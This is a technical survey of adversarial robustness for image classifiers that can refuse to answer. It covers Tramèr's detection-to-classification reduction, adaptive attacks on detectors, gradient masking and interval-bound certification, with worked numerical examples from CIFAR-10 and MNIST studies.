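### How far the search can stray

If the attacker moves the image by up to η and the defender's search then moves it by up to ξ, the chosen neighbour can be as far as η + ξ from the clean image. The network must therefore make no confident mistakes within that distance, which is larger than the attacker's limit of η.

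Wu and colleagues prove that MCN classifies every altered copy of an image correctly if two conditions hold. First, the network must not give any wrong class a probability of *p* or more anywhere within η + ξ of the clean image. Second, every altered copy must have a neighbour within ξ where the network gives the correct class a probability of at least *p*. An exact search then chooses the correct class, and no wrong class has a probability above 1 − *p* at the chosen point. The second condition holds automatically if ξ is at least η and the network gives the correct class a probability of at least *p* on the clean image, because the search can then reach the clean image.

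Their rejection experiment suggests how many images this guarantee covers. Within 0.020, they found wrong answers with a confidence of 0.90 or more for 14.7% of the images, and 10% of the clean images fell below that confidence. With η = ξ = 0.010, at least 75% of the images therefore meet both conditions, provided that the attack missed no such answers. But the network without the extra search withstood the attack at 0.010 on 89% of the images. MCN may do better than 75%, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, but the theorem doesn't promise any improvement over the plain network here.

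### A test with 9,000 attempts

Wu and colleagues tested MCN on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that an adversarially trained network classified correctly. They attacked each image nine times, once for each wrong class, with 1,000 steps of PGD. MCN then searched around each of the 9,000 resulting images for 500 steps, using the same radius as the attack.

| | Radius 0.010 | Radius 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that changed the label | 352 | 469 |
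| Labels that MCN restored | 94 | 114 |
| Attempts that left the label correct | 8,648 | 8,531 |
| Correct labels that MCN lost | 27 | 20 |
| Correct before MCN | 96.1% | 94.8% |
| Correct after MCN | 96.8% | 95.8% |

MCN restored about a quarter of the changed labels. At the smaller radius, it reduced the number of wrong answers from 352 to 285. In another 208 of the changed cases, the correct class ranked second in confidence among the ten neighbours the search returned. That could help a person who checks the top two candidates, but a classifier that must name one class still gets these cases wrong.

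These percentages are shares of attempts, so they cannot be compared with robust accuracy, which counts an image as a failure if any attempt on it succeeds. The 285 remaining wrong answers could belong to anywhere from 32 to 285 images. MCN rescues an image only if it corrects all of the image's changed labels and keeps the others correct. If about 11% of the images account for all 352 changed labels, as the rejection experiment at this radius suggests, those images have roughly three each on average. The 94 restored labels might then have rescued dozens of images or none.

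The attack also took no account of the defender's search. It raised the network's confidence in a wrong class at the altered image itself, whereas MCN answers according to the most confident point nearby. An attacker who knew this could look for an altered image *z* that maximises

$$\max_{j \neq y}\;\max_{u \in \mathcal{N}(z,\xi)} h_j(u) \;-\; \max_{u \in \mathcal{N}(z,\xi)} h_y(u)$$

which is positive exactly when an exact MCN search would choose a wrong class. With both radii at 0.010, a confident mistake 0.018 from the clean image is out of reach for the attacker, but the attacker can move the image 0.010 in that direction and the defender's search will do the rest. Wu and colleagues did not run an attack of this kind, so the gain of less than one percentage point at the smaller radius is probably an optimistic estimate.

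A later defence, from *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (2021), also raises confidence but does not compare classes. It adds a layer in front of the network that alters each input to raise confidence in the class already predicted. This normally leaves the answer unchanged, so it cannot correct a mistake, but it can make the network look more robust by interfering with gradient-based attacks. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested the layer with an attack that uses only the predicted labels. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 66.6%, the same as for the network without the layer and below the 79.2% reported in the original paper. They examined nine defences that run an optimisation for each input and concluded that none significantly improved on static defences, which keep both the input and the network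 fixed. Four of the nine weakened a network that was already robust.

### From rejection to classification at half the budget

In theory, searching for an accepted neighbour can do much more than MCN did. Tramèr proved that any classifier with rejection (he calls it a *detector*) can be turned into a classifier that always answers and is just as robust to perturbations half as large. If the detector's robust error with detection is β at perturbation size ε, the new classifier's standard robust error is at most β at ε/2. The construction has three steps.

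1. Run the detector on the input. If it names a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects, find any input within ε/2 that it accepts and return that input's class.
3. If no such input exists, return a class at random.

Suppose the detector is robust at ε on a clean image *x*, meaning that it classifies *x* correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every input within ε of *x*. Suppose an attacker then moves the image by at most ε/2, to *x*′. If the detector accepts *x*′, it classifies it correctly. If it rejects *x*′, the second step has at least one accepted input to find, which is *x* itself. Any accepted input the search returns is within ε/2 of *x*′ and therefore within ε of *x*, so its predicted class is correct. The random guess is never used. The new classifier can therefore fail at ε/2 only on images where the detector fails at ε.

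Suppose the budget is 8 grey levels and an attacker moves an image along a straight line. The detector answers correctly for changes of up to 2 levels, rejects between 2 and 9, and accepts a wrong class from 9 onwards.

| Change, in grey levels | Detector | Accepted inputs within 4 levels on this line | New classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Not needed | Correct |
| 4 | Reject | 0 to 2, all correct | Correct |
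| 6 | Reject | 2 is correct, 9 to 10 are wrong | Correct or wrong |
| 8 | Reject | 9 to 12, all wrong | Wrong |

In the last two rows, the detector safely rejects both images, but the new classifier may misclassify them because it searches beyond the original budget. Choosing the nearest accepted input, as the third version of HCNN does, would not help here because an image at 6 levels is closer to the wrong answers, which start at 9, than to the correct ones, which end at 2.

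Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. A clean image is like a valid codeword, and searching for an accepted input is like finding the codeword nearest to a garbled message.

He also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any input if a point within ε/2 of it is classified differently, which is the ideal consistency rule in Theorem 1 of Chen and colleagues with α = 0. The first construction preserves the detector's clean accuracy. In the second, clean accuracy may fall as low as the original classifier's robust accuracy, because the new detector rejects clean images within ε/2 of a class boundary.

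Limits on robust classifiers therefore also apply to detectors at twice the distance. If no classifier can exceed a certain robust accuracy at ε with a given amount of training data, no detector can exceed it at 2ε with the same amount. (The paper prints ε/2 in one such corollary, but 2ε follows from the theorem.) This does not extend to limits due to computing time, because the new classifier may take impractically long to run.

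### Testing whether a detection claim is plausible

Tramèr uses the theorem mainly to check published results. It converts a claim about how well a detector scores into a claim about how robust an ordinary classifier is. The second claim is easier to judge because researchers know fairly well how robust the best ordinary classifiers are, while few people have a sense of what a good detector should score.

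For example, Miller and colleagues claimed in 2019 that their CIFAR-10 detector had a robust accuracy of 75% at an L2 budget of 2.9. Such a detector would yield a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45, where the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 30%. When a paper reports only error rates for the detector, Tramèr adds up the share of clean images the detector wrongly flags, the share of attacked images it misses, and the classifier's error on clean images. For one CIFAR-10 detector from 2021, the sum was 20% + 19% + 5% = 44%, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56% at an L2 budget of 4. The best known classifier reached 10% at a budget of 2. The same detector's results on MNIST used a budget of 8.9, which is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could replace many of the digits with different ones.

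Of the 14 claims, 12 were implausible, which Tramèr attributes mainly to how the designers tested their detectors. Most used only fixed attacks that ignored the detector. Others designed attacks for the detector, but these were probably weak.

One objection is that the implied classifier needs an impossibly long search, so perhaps its robustness isn't surprising. Tramèr concedes that he cannot rule this out, but replies that nobody knows how to achieve robustness through more computation alone. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, which suggests that the bottleneck is data, and his construction needs no additional data. It also uses extra computation only when answering, whereas a method with unlimited computation could use it for training too. This gives reason to doubt the 12 claims but doesn't refute them. Researchers had already broken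 several of these detectors with stronger attacks.

The argument is weaker for *certified* defences, which come with a mathematical proof for each image. With unlimited time, one could certify any robust classifier by checking every neighbour, so an inefficient classifier with a better certificate would not be surprising. Even so, the published figures fit the factor of two closely. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr considered had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. The classifier had 33% at 8/255, and the detector had 32% at 16/255.

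### What is left when the search is approximate

For a neural network, the second step of Tramèr's construction is an intractable optimisation problem. A defender could run PGD instead, as Wu and colleagues do, but the guarantee assumes that the search finds an accepted neighbour whenever one exists. If PGD fails to find one, the classifier has to guess, even on an image where the detector is perfectly robust. With ten classes, it guesses correctly one time in ten. An attacker can also choose an altered image from which PGD will fail, for instance one in a region where the confidence hardly changes.

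Part of the argument still holds even if PGD searches badly. If the detector is robust at ε on an image, any accepted neighbour that PGD finds for an altered copy within ε/2 has the correct class. A defender who kept refusing when PGD found nothing, instead of guessing, would therefore get more correct answers without more mistakes at that distance. A poor search does more harm to a consistency rule, which accepts an input whenever its search misses a class change.

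A defender never knows for certain that the detector is robust at ε, but can partly check by running the search once for each class. If the search finds accepted neighbours from different classes within ε/2 of the input, at least one of them is misclassified. Both are within ε of the clean image if the attacker moved it by no more than ε/2, so the detector isn't robust on that image and the theorem doesn't apply. The defender can detect this without knowing the true label and refuse to answer.

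Tramèr leaves an efficient version of the construction as an open problem and thinks it implausible, at least with this method.

### Running the reduction in the other direction

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* as a significant step towards an efficient reduction, but they approximate the converse reduction, which turns a classifier into a detector. Like CPR, their rule uses PGD to look for a class change, so its search leads to refusals rather than answers.

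To see how close the approximation comes to the ideal, they trained networks at a budget of 4/255 and compared the networks' accuracy at 4/255 without rejection to their accuracy at 8/255 with rejection. The first column of numbers shows the accuracy of networks trained and attacked at 8/255 without rejection.

| Dataset and network | No rejection, 8/255 | No rejection, 4/255 | Rejection, 8/255 |
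|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 47.8% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 42.9% | 60.2% | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 18.1% | 30.7% | 30.7% |

The last two columns agree to within 0.1 percentage points, as one would expect if rejection doubled the budget a network can withstand. But all the figures come from gradient searches, and attacking the rule is harder because the attack must account for the rule's own search. If that attack missed more failures than the plain attack did, the true figures in the last column would be lower.

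### Adapting to the test batch

The full defence, TLDR, combines rejection with *transduction*, which means using the unlabelled test inputs in training. After receiving a batch of test images, some of which an attacker may have altered, it trains a new network. The training loss adds a term to the usual adversarial terms for the labelled training images. This term, with a weight of 0.176, penalises changes of prediction near each test image, using the network's own prediction as the label. The trained network then rejects any input whose predicted class changes within a quarter of the budget.

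The theory behind TLDR uses a rejection radius of ε/3. Suppose the network gives the correct class everywhere within ε/3 of the point one third of the way from the clean image to the attacked one. That point is at most 2ε/3 from the attacked image, so the neighbourhoods of radius ε/3 around the two share at least one input, which the network classifies correctly. If the rule accepts the attacked image, the network gives a single class throughout that image's neighbourhood, so that class must be the correct one. The network therefore only has to be robust at a point within ε/3 of the clean image, even though the attacked image may be as far as ε away.

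From this, Palumbo and colleagues derive an error bound that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training images, provided that some classifier in the chosen family makes no mistakes within 2ε/3. But the defender doesn't know where the clean image is, so the theoretical method has to look for a classifier that is stable around every possible position of that intermediate point. It may not find one, and they can guarantee that it will only if some classifier is robust out to 2ε, the same condition as for transduction without rejection.

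### Attacking a network that does not exist yet

An attacker has to submit the images before TLDR trains its final network, so Palumbo and colleagues simulate the defence. In each of ten rounds, the attacker trains a copy of the network on the current batch, then uses their distance-based objective to alter the images so that they fool all the copies trained so far. The attack modifies this objective while the copy still classifies an image correctly. It drops the term that keeps the image away from the class boundary, because the image has to cross the boundary before it can move away from it. The attacker also leaves an image unaltered if earlier copies failed more often on the clean version than on the altered one, since refusing a clean image counts as an error.

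The objective made a large difference on CIFAR-10. The ten-round attack reduced TLDR's robust accuracy to 85.3% with ordinary cross-entropy and to 73.9% with the distance-based objective. AutoAttack, run once against a single copy, reduced it to 75.6%, so retraining in rounds helped the attack little without an objective that takes rejection into account.

The next table separates the effects of the two components for the same small network (ResNet-20), with robust accuracy in per cent.

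| | CIFAR-10, no rejection | CIFAR-10, rejection | MNIST, no rejection | MNIST, rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the test-batch term | 51.6 | 72.5 | 93.5 | 97.5 |
| With the test-batch term | 51.6 | 73.9 | 90.0 | 96.7 |

Rejection adds more than 20 points on CIFAR-10, but adapting to the test batch adds only 1.4. Adapting lowers accuracy on MNIST, where the network was a LeNet. Palumbo and colleagues report the same figures in their 2023 version and suggest that knowing the test images doesn't help on MNIST because robust predictions there are already easy to learn.

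Waiting for the test batch may help TLDR more by hiding the final network from the attacker than by letting the network adapt. The paper's main comparison gives 63.4% for a fixed CIFAR-10 network with rejection, which the attacker can examine directly. The table gives 72.5% for a network with rejection but no test-batch term, which the attacker can approach only through copies. So 9.1 points of TLDR's 10.5-point lead over the fixed network appear without any learning from the test images, though the attacks were not identical.

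Palumbo and colleagues report that TLDR, with a larger network, reaches robust accuracies of 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and 57.9% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, compared with 71.1% and 42.7% for the best classifiers without rejection or transduction. TLDR's figures count refusing an altered image as a success. It refused 11.1% of the CIFAR-10 inputs and 17.1% of the CIFAR-100 inputs, so the share it answered correctly may be as low as 70.5% and 40.8%, slightly below the classifiers that always answer. The improvement is large if refusing does no harm, but an operator who needs a class for every image might gain nothing.

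The 2023 version cited Tramèr's plausibility check as evidence for its results, because 73.9% was below the 79% that the best classifier had achieved at half the budget. The newer 81.6% is above 79%. But the check provides little evidence for or against TLDR, because the best classifiers have improved since Tramèr collected his figures and his theorem applies to a fixed detector, not one that retrains on every batch.

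Training TLDR takes up to twice as much computation as ordinary adversarial training, and the defender has to repeat it for every new batch. That rules out uses such as reading road signs, which needs an immediate answer. A single attack takes several full training runs, so checking the published figures also takes a lot of computation.

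## What a search that finds nothing does and does not show

If a search finds no rejected input, the neighbourhood may contain none, or the search may have missed one.

A search can miss a nearby input that meets the goal in two ways. An *objective gap* occurs when the surrogate objective takes its best value at an input that doesn't meet the goal, so the search would report nothing even with a perfect optimiser. An *optimiser gap* occurs when the objective is right but the gradient steps never reach its best value.

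The next table shows which gaps affect the objectives that Chen and colleagues used. The last row is the two-class linear model, which a formula solves exactly.

| Rule | Rejection search | Evasion search |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold above one half | Optimiser | Optimiser |
| Confidence threshold below one half | Optimiser | Both |
| Rectified confidence, threshold above one half | Optimiser | Optimiser |
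| Extra reject class | Both | Both |
| Consistency rule (CPR) | Both | Both |
| Confidence threshold on a two-class linear model | Neither | Neither |

Smoothing adds a very small objective gap to searches for rejections under a confidence threshold. With ten classes, τ = 100 and a threshold of 0.7, a perfect optimiser could miss a rejection only if the lowest confidence in the neighbourhood was between 0.684 and 0.7. The margin objectives for a reject class have no objective gap. CPR also has a wider optimiser gap than the other rules, because most searches against it rely on approximate gradients.

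An evaluator who knows of a failure that the search missed can compute the objective at that input to tell whether the objective or the optimiser was responsible. Suppose a search for a high reject probability stopped at an accepted input with a probability of 0.45. If the missed input has a reject probability of 0.34, the objective ranked the two in the wrong order. If it has 0.60, the optimiser failed to find a better point. By this reasoning, the optimiser was the reason HCMOA missed the accepted mistakes on SVHN that AutoAttack found, provided that CCAT's threshold was above one half.

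### Evidence in one direction

For image *i*, let *s<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if a search found an input on which the actual rule fails, and let *e<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if such an input exists. A failure that someone has found must exist, so *s<sub>i</sub>* is never larger than *e<sub>i</sub>*, and

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

Evaluators publish the error rate that their searches find. If the searches succeed on 500 of 1,000 images, the true error on those images is at least 50% and could be as high as 100%. Testing a different 1,000 images might move the published figure by about three percentage points in either direction, but missed failures can only make it too low.

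A search can miss failures, so the error it measures is a lower bound on the true error. Comparing these lower bounds can rank two rules in the wrong order. Suppose one rule has a measured error of 43% and another has 50%. If their true errors are 60% and 50%, both measurements are valid lower bounds, but the rule that looks better is worse. The comparison is fair only if the searches find about the same share of the existing failures for both rules, and a rule that is harder to search tends to look better than it is.

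Repeating the search rules out only failures that are easy to find. The evaluator doesn't know the chance that a random start will reach a failure. If it is 10%, 15 independent starts will all miss about 21% of the time. If it is 0.1%, they will all miss 98.5% of the time.

### Detectors that looked strong

Past results on detectors suggest that searches often miss many inputs that evade them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all ten with objectives fitted to each one. Six were much less effective than their designers believed even when the attack ignored the detector. Against fitted attacks, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Carlini and Wagner chose the first seven papers published on the subject rather than selecting weak detectors.

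Grosse and colleagues built one of the detectors by retraining an MNIST network with an extra class for adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner first attacked the original network and ran the resulting images through the retrained one. It flagged 98.5% of them and classified half of the rest correctly, so fewer than 1% were both accepted and misclassified. They then ran the same attack directly on the retrained network, and the attack succeeded every time.

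That 100% means little by itself, because the attack had no budget and looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong digit. It is more informative that the detector increased the average L2 distance of that change by only about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26.

Gong and colleagues had instead trained a separate detector, which was 98% accurate on images from an attack that ignored it. To attack both models at once, Carlini and Wagner combined them into a single function with one more output than there are classes. With *Z<sub>i</sub>* for the classifier's logits and *D* for the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the input, the extra output is

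$$G_{N+1} = (D + 1)\,\max_j Z_j$$

and the other outputs are the logits themselves. With logits of 6, 2 and 1, a detector score of 0.5 makes the extra output 9, which is the largest, so the combined function rejects the input. A score of −0.5 makes it 3, and the first class wins. (The formula needs the largest logit to be positive. Adding a constant to all the logits can ensure this without changing the predicted class.) An attack on the combined function doesn't need a weight to balance the classifier against the detector. It too succeeded every time, at an average distance of 2.31.

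On CIFAR-10, neither detector increased the distance by as much as 5%. Even against the attack not designed to evade them, they had to flag 40% of clean images to catch 70% of attacked ones.

Carlini and Wagner warn that the most obvious objective often makes a defence look much stronger than it is. Later work supports this. Chen and colleagues write that strong attacks tailored to the defence have broken most defences against adversarial examples, citing a 2020 study by Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry and work by Athalye and colleagues.

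A plausibility check is a weak substitute for such an attack. In the table where Tramèr compares detectors with classifiers at half the budget, the claim by Grosse and colleagues implies a robust accuracy of at least 98% on MNIST, and the best classifier reached 94%. An excess of four points is hardly alarming, yet a fitted attack got past this detector on every image. (The two tests measured distance in different norms.)

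### Gradient masking

Even with a well-chosen objective, a gradient search may miss nearby failures because the gradients don't point towards them. This is called *gradient masking*. It widens the optimiser gap, sometimes so much that the search cannot move.

The two-class linear model from earlier has a margin of 2 on the clean image, absolute weights that add up to 4, and a threshold of 0.8. The rule starts to reject when every pixel has moved by about 0.153 in the worst direction. If the classifier first rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1, and the clean pixels are already multiples of 0.1, a tiny change to a pixel has no effect. The gradient is then zero, and PGD stays at the clean image whatever the budget. But if every pixel moves by slightly more than 0.15 in the worst direction, rounding turns the change into 0.2. The margin falls to 1.2 and the confidence to 0.769, so the rule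 rejects the image. PGD therefore misses rejected inputs that are no farther away than they were without rounding.

An attacker with less information may do better in such a case. Carlini and Wagner reason that if an attacker with full access to the detector fails, one without access will fail too. This is true of the best possible attacks, but in practice a masked gradient can make the attacker with full access fail where the other succeeds. An attacker who didn't know about the rounding step and ran PGD on a copy of the model without it would find the change of 0.2 immediately and could then try it on the real classifier.

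Gradient masking can be accidental or partial. Carlini and Wagner build their objectives from logits because probabilities can vary by several orders of magnitude during a search. When they do, no fixed weight balances the objective against the size of the change. The tests for a broken search catch many such problems, but passing them doesn't prove that the gradients are informative.

### Automating the fitted attack

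Tailoring an attack to a defence takes an expert's time, so many defences never face a tailored attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured whether language models could do this work without help. The benchmark includes real defences from research and simplified versions that resemble homework exercises. The paper's agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. A stronger model broke 21% of the real defences but only 54% of the exercises, so success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on the real defences.

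These rates also determine how much an evaluator can learn from a failed automated attack. Suppose every real defence in the benchmark can be broken, and an evaluator is 90% sure a new one can be broken too. An agent with a success rate of 21% fails on 79% of breakable defences, so after a failed attempt the evaluator should still be about 88% sure. If the agent could break 95% of them, the same failure would lower the evaluator's confidence to about 31%. The published rates date from early 2025 and probably understate what current models can do. An evaluator who relies on such an agent should therefore measure its success rate on defences known to be breakable.

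### Proving that the rule rejects no neighbour

A proof closes both gaps because it covers every neighbour at once. The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, starts with the range of values each pixel can take and calculates the range of each neuron, layer by layer.

Consider an invented network with two pixels, *x*₁ and *x*₂, both 0.5 on the clean image. It has two hidden neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative, and it computes the margin between the correct class and the other class:

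$$a = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad b = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 0.9), \qquad m = 2a - 2b$$

On the clean image, *a* is 1, *b* is 0.1 and the margin is 1.8. With a threshold of 0.7, the rule accepts the correct class if the margin is at least 0.847.

If each pixel can change by up to 0.1, each stays between 0.4 and 0.6, and their sum stays between 0.8 and 1.2. So *a* is between 0.8 and 1.2, and *b* is between 0 and 0.3. Taking the smallest *a* and the largest *b*, the margin is at least 2 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.0, so the confidence is at least 0.731 everywhere in the neighbourhood. This proves that the rule rejects no neighbour and accepts no wrong answer.

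| Radius | Lower bound from intervals | True minimum margin | Conclusion from intervals | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | No rejection | No rejection |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | Undecided | No rejection |
| 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.8 | Undecided | Rejection possible |

At a radius of 0.2, the bound is too loose to be conclusive. It combines the smallest *a* with the largest *b*, but no single image has both, because the smallest *a* requires dark pixels and the largest *b* requires bright ones.

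Splitting the problem into cases removes this error. If the second neuron is off, *b* is 0 and the margin is 2*a*, which is at least 1.2. If it is on, substituting the two formulas gives a margin of exactly 1.8. Both margins are above 0.847, so the rule rejects no image within 0.2. Within 0.3, the rule rejects the image with both pixels at 0.2, which has a margin of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.690.

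Exact verifiers extend this idea to larger networks. Each neuron that can be either on or off within the neighbourhood can double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons can produce up to about a billion. A verifier can often settle many cases together with a single bound, but its worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the number of these neurons.

A bound too loose to rule out a rejection can still rule out evasion. At a radius of 0.3, the interval bound guarantees only that the margin is at least −0.6, so a rejection is still possible. But the rule accepts a wrong answer only if the margin is −0.847 or lower. This proves that no evasion search can succeed at that radius.

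With more than two classes, the evaluator needs a lower bound *m<sub>j</sub>* on the margin between the correct class and each wrong class *j*. The probability of the correct class is then at least

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-m_j}}$$

With ten classes and equal bounds on the margins, each margin must be at least 3.04 to guarantee a confidence of 0.7. Proving that the class stays the same only requires margins above zero, so it is easier than proving that the classifier won't reject the input.

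### Certified classification with a reject class

In 2021, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter used interval bounds to train networks with an extra reject class. Their certified detector's CIFAR-10 results, 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255, fitted Tramèr's factor of two. The training loss, as Chen and colleagues describe it, has one term for classifying perturbed images correctly, one for classifying clean images correctly, and one that lets the network either classify an image or reject it. The third term is small if either the true class or the reject class scores higher than every wrong class. In both cases, the classifier can't accept a wrong answer.

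Interval bounds make it hard to prove that a wrong class never wins within a neighbourhood. Suppose that across the neighbourhood the true logit falls from 4 to 1 while the reject logit rises from 0 to 3 at the same rate, and a wrong logit stays at 1.5. The true and reject logits cross at 2, so the larger of them is always at least 2 and the wrong class never wins. But their separate ranges, 1 to 4 and 0 to 3, guarantee only that the larger is at least 1, which is too low to rule out the wrong class.

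Training with these bounds also makes it difficult to achieve high accuracy on clean images. According to Chen and colleagues, Sheikholeslami and colleagues compensated by giving clean images a weight of 2 on MNIST and 2.9 on CIFAR-10.

The certificate rules out only evasion, so a network could still reject every altered copy of a certified image. To prove that the network classifies those copies instead of rejecting them, the evaluator would have to show that the true class scores higher than both the reject class and the wrong classes on every copy.

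The reject-class network that Chen and colleagues used in their comparisons has no certificate. They kept the training loss but replaced the interval bounds with PGD, because they were not studying verified robustness. The network's robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 was 46.7% at 8/255. That figure is an upper bound, which a better attack could lower, whereas the certified network's 37% is a lower bound that holds against any attack.

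A proof can also replace the search inside a consistency rule. Tramèr points out that a defender could accept an input only when a certificate shows that the predicted class is constant around it. A certificate can fail on a safe input, so this rule errs by rejecting too much, while CPR errs by accepting too much.

### Losses for training a robust rejector

An objective gap can also arise in training, where minimizing the smooth loss may not produce the classifier with the lowest true loss. *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani, 2025) studies when this happens. A smooth loss is *calibrated* if bringing it close to its minimum also brings the true loss close to its minimum. The paper's theorems cover only two-class linear classifiers and L2 perturbations.

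Such a classifier computes a score and refuses when the score is between −ρ and ρ. A perturbation of size γ can move the score by up to γ. Let *d* be the cost of refusing, with 1 for a mistake, and let η be the probability that the positive class is correct. The expected true loss then depends on the score:

| Score | Expected loss | With *d* = 0.2 and η = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Between −ρ + γ and ρ − γ: refuses | *d* | 0.20 |
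| Between ρ − γ and ρ + γ: could go either way | 1 − η + η*d* | 0.36 |
| Above ρ + γ: answers "positive" | 1 − η | 0.20 |

Shah and colleagues prove that no differentiable convex loss is calibrated here. The table suggests why. When η is slightly below 0.8, refusing is best, so the smooth loss must be lowest in the first range. When η is slightly above 0.8, answering is best, so the loss must be lowest in the third. At exactly 0.8, a continuous loss therefore has a minimum in both the first and third ranges. A convex function with two minima is flat between them, so scores in the second range have the same minimal smooth loss, although their true loss is 0.36. Without perturbations, γ is zero and there is no second range, so the problem does not arise.

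They also rule out losses whose expected value is *quasi-concave*, meaning that it has no dip in the middle and is lowest at one end of the range of scores. Such losses never favour refusing. By contrast, Bao and colleagues had found that this shape guarantees calibration when the classifier must always answer.

Shah and colleagues propose two other losses, a shifted double sigmoid and a shifted double ramp, but they don't prove that either is calibrated. They offer plots instead, which they base on the condition that the classifier should answer whenever η is above one half. That condition seems to be wrong. Under their own definition of the true loss, with *d* = 0.2 and η = 0.6, answering has an expected loss of 0.4 and refusing only 0.2. The argument above doesn't rely on this condition, so the result for convex losses stands, but the plots are not good evidence that the two proposed losses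 are calibrated.

The experiments don't help much either. They used artificial two-dimensional data, and with *d* = 0.2 the double sigmoid loss reached its lowest error, 0.2, with a classifier that rejected every test point. Even without an attack, accuracy on the accepted points never exceeded 51% with this loss, although a straight line separates the two classes almost perfectly.

### Proofs or stronger searches

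People usually defend strong heuristic tests as the practical standard because proofs are too loose or take too much computation for the networks they want to use. These two objections apply to different methods. Exact verification can take a great deal of computation. Interval bounds take about as much as two forward passes, far less than a search with thousands of steps, but they can be extremely loose. If the absolute weights into each neuron add up to 4, every layer can make the ranges four times as wide, so an initial width of 16/255 could grow to more than 65,000 after ten layers. The bounds are useful mainly for networks trained to keep them narrow, and this training tends to reduce clean accuracy.

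For an existing network, a strong search is often the only test that gives an informative number. But certified networks can still compete. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, the certified detector provably handles 32% of images, while attacks reduced every method that Chen and colleagues tested to 21.9% or less. Those methods had trained at 8/255, so the comparison is uneven, but better attacks can't reverse the order because they can only lower the second figure. At 8/255, the certified detector's 37% is below the 57.1% that CPR kept under attack. Only a stronger attack on CPR, or a proof about it, could show how much of that lead is real.

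Proofs are most practical at small radii, where the ranges are narrow, and rejection searches often use small radii. A proof can also rule out refusals by CPR without analyzing its inner search, because CPR refuses an input only after finding a real class change within its consistency radius. If a certificate shows that the base network's prediction is constant within some distance of the clean image, CPR can't refuse any input closer than that distance minus the consistency radius. CPR's consistency radius on CIFAR-10 is 1.4 grey levels, so a certificate for 3.4 levels would prove that CPR answers every input within 2 levels of the clean image, a quarter of the usual budget.
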